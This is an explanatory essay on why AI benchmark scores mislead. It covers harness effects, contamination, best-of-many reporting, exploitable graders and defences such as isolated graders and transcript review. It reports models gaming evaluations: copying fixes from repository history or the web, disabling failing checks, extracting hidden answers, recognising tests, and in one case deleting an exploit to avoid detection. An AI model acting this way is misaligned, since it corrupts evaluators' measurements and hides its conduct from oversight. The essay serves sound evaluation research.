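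Errors in the answer key penalise justified confidence, as they do in the forecasting tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated as well as more accurate.

Lists of good practice can prevent some of this. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, an agent could pass or fail a task for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, and in seven the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 practices, from defining the skill to naming someone who will answer questions about the benchmark. Of the 24 benchmarks it scored, 14 reported neither repeated runs nor a measure of uncertainty, and 17 provided no easy way to reproduce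 the original results.

A benchmark can follow such a list and still support the wrong conclusion. GPQA scored 11 out of 15 on Reuel and colleagues' scale, twice the score of the widely used MMLU, yet Reuel later criticised its use as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The list mostly covers whether builders explained and documented their choices. Its creators acknowledge that judging whether the questions measure the skill requires experts in the subject.

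### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the task and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for one model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

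| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7%, which cost about $26,000, and 99.9%, which cost about $19,000. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

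Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar features tripled Sol's scores.

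According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge can also change how agents rank. A clinic should therefore test an adviser in the software its staff will use, and again when that software changes.

### One total or a profile

A clinic with results for several properties may want to combine them into one number. Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, show what this gains and loses. They measure an agent's reliability in four areas: consistency when it repeats a task, robustness to rewording and technical faults, predictability of its own failures, and safety. Their overall score leaves safety out:

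$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}}\right)$$

They exclude safety because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

The results page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model an overall reliability of 0.81, although it completed only 60.3% of the tasks. It scored 0.80 for consistency, 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 for predictability, which is one minus the Brier score. An agent that ignored the task and always gave itself a 60.3% chance of success would score 0.76 for predictability, higher than GPT-5.2. The model's stated confidence also barely separated successes from failures. When a success was compared with a failure, the success had the higher confidence only 57% of the time. A clinic that wanted the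 AI to hand doubtful cases to a person would need to know this, but couldn't tell it from the overall score.

Even the separate safety score of 0.97 combines how often the model broke a rule with how severe the violations were. The model broke a rule in about 5% of cases, and the average severity of those violations was 0.625, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of about 0.03. Frequent trivial violations could produce the same figure.

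A useless program can also score well on consistency and predictability, so these scores need to be read alongside accuracy. An agent that did nothing, failed every task and predicted each failure with certainty would score perfectly on both.

The argument for a total score is that people have to choose one system, and a long profile lets every developer advertise whichever measure it leads. But equal weights imply a judgement about how much each kind of failure matters, and Rabanser and colleagues advise users to change the weights to fit the job. A clinic could first exclude any system that breaks serious rules too often, then weight the remaining measures by how much harm each kind of failure would do there. Publishing the whole profile lets another clinic do the same with its own weights.

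Small differences in either kind of result deserve little weight. GPT-5.2 ranked tenth of 15 agents on this test, but each agent attempted only 26 tasks, with five attempts per task. The standard error of GPT-5.2's accuracy is between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on how often the five attempts at a task had the same result.

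## How published benchmarks are gamed

Suppose the clinic benchmark's builders publish it and hospitals start choosing advisers by their scores. A developer whose AI scores 60% now has a reason to raise that number, and teaching the AI to reason about phone calls is only one way to do it. The argument that publication makes a score less trustworthy has four premises:

1. Publication makes the score a target, because buyers and developers use it to compare systems.
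2. The items, their format or the grader come within reach of developers or of the AI itself.
3. Optimisation finds a route to a high score that is cheaper than acquiring the skill.
4. The score does not show which route the AI took.

If all four premises hold, a higher score is weaker evidence of skill than it was before publication. The third premise fails if a benchmark offers no easier way to score well than having the skill. Competition for a high score then pushes developers to build better systems.

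### Routes to a high score

| Route | How it could happen with the clinic benchmark | Does anyone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The published clinics and their answers end up in the AI's training text. | No. A developer can collect them from the web without noticing. |
| Training on look-alike items | A developer trains the AI on thousands of clinics from the same generator. | Someone chooses the training data, perhaps only to teach the skill. |
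| Selective reporting | A developer tests 20 versions of its AI and publishes the best score. | Someone chooses what to publish, though not necessarily to mislead. |
| Exploiting the grader | The AI finds the answer file or changes the recorded result. | No person has to. Training can reward it unnoticed. |
| Recognising the test | The AI checks the risk groups when a question looks like a test item, but not in ordinary work. | No person has to, and the AI's own intent is hard to establish. |

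For measurement purposes, the US standards agency NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model understood the rules. A model that uses an answer file without knowing this is against the rules still gets a score that overstates its skill, so the model's intent matters less for measurement than for assigning blame.

Contamination can also happen during a test if the AI has internet access, even when the items are newer than its training data. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that some models were looking up benchmark answers online, according to NIST. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

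### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an AI real bug reports from 12 public software projects and runs hidden tests on its repairs. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

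Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. To explain the decision, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

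Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%. The best models already scored close to that.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original problems or repairs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

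These results show that the models had seen some of the items. OpenAI also reports evidence that exposure made success more likely, but it does not estimate how many points exposure added. Flawed tests lower scores and exposure raises them, so the 80.9% score could have been too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because when it questioned models about that benchmark, it found less contamination and none could recite a complete repair. On the 731 public problems, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some of these had tests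 too weak to catch an incomplete repair, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the problem didn't state.

### Practising for the format

A developer can train a model for a test without including any test items in the training data, and this can raise scores substantially. For example, training on CLadder's questions took Clarke and colleagues' open models from little better than guessing to nearly perfect scores.

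In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on different mixtures of other examples and data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model had mostly learned what this kind of test rewards.

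LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would prefer the trained model. This objection is fair. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena scores, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data.

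People also learn by practicing on similar problems, so training a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's is a fault only if the model improves just on questions in that format. The builders of the clinic benchmark could check this by asking the same causal question in a different setting, such as whether a school should send letters to absent pupils.

A developer can also have access to benchmark questions that are not public. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of that benchmark's questions and had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50. A score on those 250 questions cannot rule out that OpenAI trained on them, though access alone is not evidence that it did.

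### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests $N$ versions and publishes only the best measured score, $\hat\beta$, can expect a higher number than from a single entry:

$$E\bigl[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\bigr] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

Picking the highest-scoring version inflates the score even when all versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of 27 identical copies would start with a score about 20 points too high on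 average.

LMArena correctly replies that the difference is ordinary noise, since the two margins overlap, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's better reply is that people keep voting after a model's release, which reduces the effect of early luck. It estimates that testing 50 versions gives an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage falls towards zero with further votes. That seems plausible, since more votes make each score less noisy. LMArena also points out that the paper's simulations use an arbitrary spread of scores. The simulation results deserve little weight anyway, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

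However, developers usually test versions that differ. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena says a good benchmark should help a developer find its best version. This is right if the winning version is better in general, but it may just suit the tastes of Arena voters. More votes can correct for luck, but they would still favor such a version because they come from the same kind of voter.

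The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer may test private versions and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so in early 2025. Both statements can be true if few academic laboratories knew about the option or had several versions to test. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

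LMArena first responded that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed, objecting that this doesn't address the problem of developers choosing the best of dozens of entries and hiding the rest. The hidden scores would also help readers judge how reliably a developer builds good models. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

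### Graders within reach

Many benchmarks for AI agents let the agent run programs, which may give it access to the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool for finding such weaknesses. BenchJack directs a coding agent to examine a benchmark, list its flaws and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. That program may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

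In tests on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The most common weaknesses behind these scores were poor separation between the agent and the grader, and graders that relied on results the agent could alter. Other benchmarks left answers where the agent could find them or graded replies too leniently. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, so a benchmark with a single flaw that affects every task can be easier to exploit than one with dozens that each affect one task.

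Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark before BenchJack attacked it again. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but on six benchmarks BenchJack found new ones that worked on many tasks. On the other four, which had sounder designs, up to three rounds of repair cut the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. A more capable agent might still find exploits in those two.

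The team's lead researcher, Hao Wang, blames the way people build these tests. He told Buntz that many skip the design stages that were once standard in software projects (*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, 2026).

Wang and colleagues wrote these exploits deliberately, so their audit is strong evidence for the second premise but does not show how many published scores depend on exploits. They do cite one such score, the 81.4% that IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from records of the original repairs, and would have scored about 61% if it had failed those problems instead.

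### How models find the cheaper route

The AI company Poolside saw an example of the third premise in its own training. Over one weekend, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way. Without anyone at Poolside intending it, the model had learned to search the project's stored history for the original repair, which the benchmark's builders had left in the files.

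When the team removed the history, agents looked for the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, they tried other websites, not always successfully. An instruction not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Some cases were hard to classify. For example, on a graphics task, an agent found a similar program on its creator's website and used it for inspiration, which a human programmer might also do.

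Successful cheating may still be uncommon. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, used AI reviewers to search the logs of its past evaluations, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had passed five without a real repair, for instance by disabling the check that was failing. OpenAI's o3 had passed two by reading a newer version of the software. Marking these answers wrong would lower either model's score by at most about one percentage point. CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although failed attempts were much more common. The reviewers may have missed some cases, and the logs cover only models released by late 2025.

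Newer models also try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked 475 runs of each model on its cybersecurity tests for banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives attempt rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. The counts cover attempts and do not measure how much cheating raised the scores.

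### One model, three scores

How evaluators count cheating can matter more than anything else about a score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

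| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each of the three ways to score attempts in which a model cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long time horizon. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust.

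An evaluator who accepted the grader's results would have reported the highest figure. METR could tell the routes apart because it examined how the model had reached its answers. Even this may not always be enough, since Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

METR concluded from other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that this review did not change its conclusions.

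### When the model recognises the test

An AI that can distinguish a test from ordinary work could behave well only in the test. The clinic's adviser might say "cannot tell" when a question is laid out neatly, like a benchmark item, but give a hurried manager confident advice based on equally poor records. Its score would be accurate for the test but would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary work.

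There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation it was in. While reasoning about one of the nearly impossible problems, GPT-5.2 predicted that hidden tests would check for the unstated setting. These observations don't show whether recognising a test changed either model's behaviour, because neither comes from a comparison of the same model's behaviour in a test and elsewhere.

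Better behaviour in tests therefore doesn't prove that a model has improved. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but no test score can settle it, because a model that hid its misconduct successfully would also score well. Evaluators would need to compare matched cases or monitor real use.

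### Scores that survived new questions

The simplest way to check for contamination is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. GPT-5.5 still did well on newly generated CLadder questions, so memorised answers cannot explain its performance. Training on similar questions could still explain it, because the new questions came from the same generator as the originals. CausalDS is stronger evidence against contamination, because the best systems also did well on its worlds, which come from a different generator.

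A faulty benchmark can also remain useful for comparisons, as FrontierMath apparently did. The four premises are therefore a reason to check a published score, but they don't establish how much to lower it. In the cases above, scores were inflated by between about one percentage point, in CAISI's logs, and perhaps 20, for IQuest-Coder-V1.

### Cheap policies for each property

Tests of decision quality have their own shortcuts, which raise a system's score without improving its decisions. In the table, "observed" means that a real AI system got a better score through the shortcut, whether or not anyone intended it. "Inferred" means that the scoring rule would reward the shortcut, but there is no direct evidence that a system has used it to raise a published score.

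| Property | Cheapest policy that scores well without it | Companion measure that exposes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Give every patient the clinic's average risk. | Resolution, or the full Brier score | Inferred |
| Abstention | Decline everything, if the test has only unanswerable questions. | Share of answerable questions answered correctly | Inferred |
| Causal prediction | Compare the two percentages in the question and ignore how staff chose whom to phone. | Accuracy on clinics where that comparison gives the wrong answer | Inferred |
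| Counterfactual sensitivity | Give everyone the same advice, if the test has only irrelevant edits. | Rate of missed changes after relevant edits | Inferred |
| Strategic reasoning | Recite the known solution to a famous game. | Results on unnamed games with new payoffs | Inferred |
| Goodhart robustness | Attempt so little that there is nothing to count as an exploit. | Amount of the real task completed honestly | Observed |
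| Any property with an automatic grader | Find the answers or alter the recorded result. | Review of the logs, plus a check hidden from the AI | Observed |

The observation about Goodhart robustness comes from the test with planted shortcuts. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest hacking rate in that test, partly because it often recorded no experiments. IQuest-Coder-V1 and the Poolside model are examples of the last row.

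Some of the inferred entries have indirect support. The classifier's success in exploiting surface features shows that CLadder contains a shortcut, though language models may not use it. The small model that solved textbook games but few unnamed ones may have been reciting memorized answers. Adding the "I abstain" line to a prompt could raise an abstention score without improving the model's judgement.

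A companion measure also becomes a target once it is published. It helps only if no simple policy scores well on both measures. The paired questions for abstention meet this condition unless a clue in the wording reveals which version is incomplete.

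## Keeping a published benchmark informative

The builders of the clinic benchmark cannot stop its score from becoming a target, but they can make the score harder to raise without the skill it is meant to measure. Each protection prevents only some kinds of score inflation. For example, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination, and a private test set addresses only one.

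| Protection | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Training on the exact questions | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| Items newer than the model | Memorised answers | Someone has to keep writing them |
| Questions about future events | Memorised and looked-up answers | Results take weeks or months |
| Generated items | Memorised answers | Invented cases may not resemble real ones |
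| Isolated grader | Altering the grader or reading its files | Engineering work on every task |
| Review of transcripts | Shortcuts that leave traces in the log | Reviewers' time and mistakes |

### Held-out sets

To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's own servers. The developer can promise or sign a contract not to store them, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that this may not prevent accidental leaks. It proposes running the test in a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, and neither can read what the other sent.

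Every score on a secret test reveals a little about its answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a developer keeps submitting random answers. Whenever a submission scores below 50, the developer reverses all its answers. The resulting answer sets average about 54 correct answers each. A majority vote over 100 of these sets gets about 79 questions right, and a vote over 400 gets about 94, although the developer has learned nothing except the answers to this test. ARC Prize's organisers have acknowledged this kind of risk. By 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

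In practice, reusing a benchmark often seems to cause little overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, which found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far. A leaderboard can enforce this with a rule called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the record by a set margin. Random submissions rarely beat the record by that much, so they reveal little about the test set.

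The Ladder offers less protection when a benchmark publishes several scores, because a submission can set a record on one combination of them without being better overall. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of scores, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of scores also grows with that logarithm, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

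They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, using random rules to choose which of two models answered each question. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, far more than an ordinary developer would make, and it is unclear how often normal development causes the same problem. Still, publishing separate task scores, which are more useful to a clinic than a total, probably makes a hidden test uninformative sooner.

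Secrecy can also backfire if the hidden questions emphasise different skills from the public ones. In a simulation from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), making every test private reduced the effect of gaming unevenly and increased it on three of 13 benchmarks. The simulation does not show whether any real benchmark behaves this way.

### Items newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training data ended. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in SciConBench, which takes its questions from Cochrane reviews. These reviews combine many medical studies to answer a question about a treatment. The main test used 268 reviews published after the training data of all the main models ended.

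But an agent with web access can look up the review, and some agents did so even when told not to. The team added a filter that removes the target review, search results published after it and any web page that mentions Cochrane. They score answers from 0 to 1 based on how many of the AI's facts the review supports and how many of the review's facts the AI covers. With the filter, the best agent's score fell from 0.508 to 0.337, and the other systems' scores fell by between 0.020 and 0.172.

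Some of that drop may come from the filter removing legitimate evidence, since sound medical papers also mention Cochrane. This effect is probably modest, because a manual check found that about 7% of what the filter removed was harmless. The filter also missed about 3% of the leaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once got around it by retrieving a review from a medical database using an identification number it had memorised, and the team had to block that route too.

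New questions go out of date, and each new batch may be harder or easier than the last. SciConBench handles this with a fixed core set and rolling panels, which are groups of reviews published in the same month. Each month the team tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories, along with three fixed control models. It tests each newly released model on the core set and up to four recent panels. The controls help readers judge whether a panel is unusually hard. Suppose a new model scores 0.38 on October's panel, its predecessor scored 0.40 on September's, and the controls fell from 0.30 to 0.25 over the same two panels. The new model is probably better, because its score is only 0.02 below its predecessor's while the controls dropped by 0.05.

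The panels are small, however, because Cochrane published those 268 reviews over about 11 months, or roughly 24 a month. Given the spread of scores in the original test, a panel of 24 has a standard error of about 0.04, while the two best agents were only 0.022 apart. Comparing models on the same reviews reduces this error somewhat, and combining four panels halves it. The core set makes comparisons across months easier, but future models may have seen its answers.

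Questions about future events, as in ForecastBench, offer the strongest protection against leaked answers because the answers do not exist yet. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and those who test on past events instead have to control what the model can find. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this control by having a model forecast 150 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When the model searched a frozen copy of the web, it did about as well as the market price. When the search only filtered pages by publication date, which lets later content through, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score.

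If the clinic benchmark's builders check it against real reminder trials, they could likewise ask for predictions before the trials finish, when nobody can leak the results.

### Generated items

When a program generates new test items, as GENSTRAT does for card games, a single leaked item gives a developer almost no advantage. But the developer can still train a model on the patterns that the generator's items share.

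*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a program must work out from data which variables affect which others. The test's generator always listed causes before their effects, so a program that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without being any better at causal inference. In another test, the generator's seed, the number that determines all its random choices, was a visible setting. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data it had seen, and then made the best choice in every round.

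Shao and colleagues built these cases as probes, so they show what can happen, but not how often. Builders can easily fix both flaws by shuffling the variables and keeping the seed secret. In Cole and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol twice tried to guess private seeds and failed. Patterns that the builders haven't noticed are harder to remove. For instance, if clinics with useful calls tended to have longer records, an AI could learn to judge calls by record length. The unfamiliar kinds of clinic in the held-out set would help reveal this.

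### What a gap between public and fresh items means

Evaluators usually estimate how much exposure has inflated a model's score on public questions by comparing it with the model's score on new ones. Suppose an AI correctly answers 84% of 400 public clinic questions and 74% of 400 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the ten-point gap would be the inflation.

If the new set happens to contain more clinics whose records cannot show the effect of calls, an AI that has seen neither set will also do worse on it. The observed gap $\Delta$ therefore has two parts:

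$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

Here $\tau$ is the advantage from exposure and $b$ is the difference in difficulty for that AI. An older model, trained before anyone published the benchmark, can help separate them. If it scores 71% on the public questions and 65% on the new ones, then $b$ is about six points and the estimated inflation is

$$(84 - 74) - (71 - 65) = 4 \text{ points}$$

This assumes the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models. The estimate is also imprecise. If all 800 questions are unrelated and the two models' results are independent, its standard error is about 4.4 points, so the true inflation could easily be zero.

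Rewording a test's questions can change their difficulty substantially. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a study in which models that had not seen HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a passage continues, scored about 21 points lower on its paraphrases. They estimate $b$ with a private set of questions that they rewrite in the same way as the public ones. Since rewriting may affect the two sets differently, they also state how large that difference could be and widen the range of their result to match. In the clinic example, if $b$ could be off by three points in either direction, the inflation could be anywhere from one to seven points, before allowing for chance.

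Rewording a question changes its difficulty less than writing a new one does, but comparing scores on the original and reworded versions misses much of the effect of contamination. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on some test questions. This raised the models' accuracy by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen, so the comparison would have revealed only about six of the 25 points. The share of the gain it would miss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%, but finding no gap after rewording is clearly weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions.

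Completely new questions can reveal more, but their difficulty may differ more from that of the originals. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a new set of school arithmetic problems built to match the older GSM8K, while others showed almost no drop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pairing each public task with an unpublished one where possible, and checking how well the two sets match before interpreting the gap in scores.

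Score inflation matters less to someone choosing between models if it affects them all about equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that it usually does. Inflation still matters to a clinic that needs to know whether an adviser is good enough to use at all.

### Graders out of the agent's reach

OWE-Bench has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents get some test cases to work with but are graded on hidden ones. When an agent submits its files, the system freezes them and sends them to a separate grader, which has no internet access and uses its own clean copy of the checking code. Before accepting a task, the builders told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and in some trials showed them the grader's code.

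Isolating the grader worked against direct tampering. Inkling, one of the weaker models, edited a task's files to hide forbidden changes, but no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. However, an isolated grader cannot stop an agent from submitting something that fits the test without doing the task. In ten runs, agents returned copies of public example parts instead of writing a program that could build new ones. They gained little because the benchmark's designers had set zero on the scale at the score such a copy would earn.

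Models scored on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases they could see. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the grader had used only the visible cases. This is evidence that agents fit their work to the cases they have, but the gap does not measure cheating. In two tasks the hidden cases deliberately came from different machines or regions, and without those tasks the average gap was 12 points.

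Isolation also has to cover everything the grader reuses. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that ran the same inputs twice, once to warm up and once to measure. A program could store its answers during the warm-up and look them up during the measured run, so the test would time only the lookup.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, the log of what an agent did, can show whether a passing score came from the intended skill. Shao and colleagues propose a method called HackDetect, in which an AI judge checks each run to see whether the test exposed an answer or some other shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit because of it. A run does not count as misleading if the agent opens a hidden file but does not use what it finds. If a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission, the score is misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

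The team applied this to 2,385 runs from agent benchmarks. The share with a misleading score or similar fault ranged from zero on five test sets to 67% on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. There, agents mostly found the paper that contained the solution and copied it. To estimate the effect on scores, the team compared runs that closely matched the source with runs on the same tasks that did not. The first group averaged 0.850 and the second 0.403, a difference of 0.447. The groups were not randomized, so they may have differed in other ways too. Four other cases, most of which compared scores with and without the shortcut, showed inflation of 0.62 to 1.00. All five are selected examples, and most benchmarks probably have much less inflation.

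On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 that copied a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones. It is therefore more likely to undercount copying than to overcount it.

The largest such review of passing runs comes from Scale AI. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had received full credit on five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not really do the task, and a "violation" only if the log also shows that it deliberately exploited a weakness. One agent put its tests in the wrong file and passed anyway, which was unearned but not a violation. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed sharply between models:

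| Developer | Earlier model | Next model shown | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent drop to better behaviour, because the runs did not all give agents the same access to the internet or to the project's history, where most of the answers were. The newest models may still be less inclined to look for answers. The AI judges matched the human labels in all 31 cases where two of the researchers agreed. Their accuracy is less certain than this suggests, because the researchers disagreed on another eight cases, which were presumably the hard ones.

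Luo and colleagues also repaired three tasks, and their results show why blocking a known exploit is not enough. In one task, they removed the protected answer from the project's history and confirmed that the old exploit failed. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent read another copy of the protected material elsewhere in the files. After the team removed that copy, agents did not reach the material in further attempts, and one passed without cheating. New runs also test whether a repaired task is still solvable. On a robotics task, three models had copied a description from the internet. Without internet access, only one of nine new attempts passed. Three repairs are too few to tell how well this approach works in general.

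Cole and colleagues had AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs on OWE-Bench's leaderboard, then checked by hand every finding they counted. They found exploit attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Eight of those runs had scored above zero. Setting those eight scores to zero did not change any model's rank or lower any model's average by more than 0.13 points.

This is good evidence that cheating did not determine that leaderboard, although the hand checks could not catch attempts that the AI reviewers had missed. The low rate also depends on agents being unable to download code or reach the grader, so it does not show that the same models would behave as well on SWE-bench Pro.

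### Open or secret

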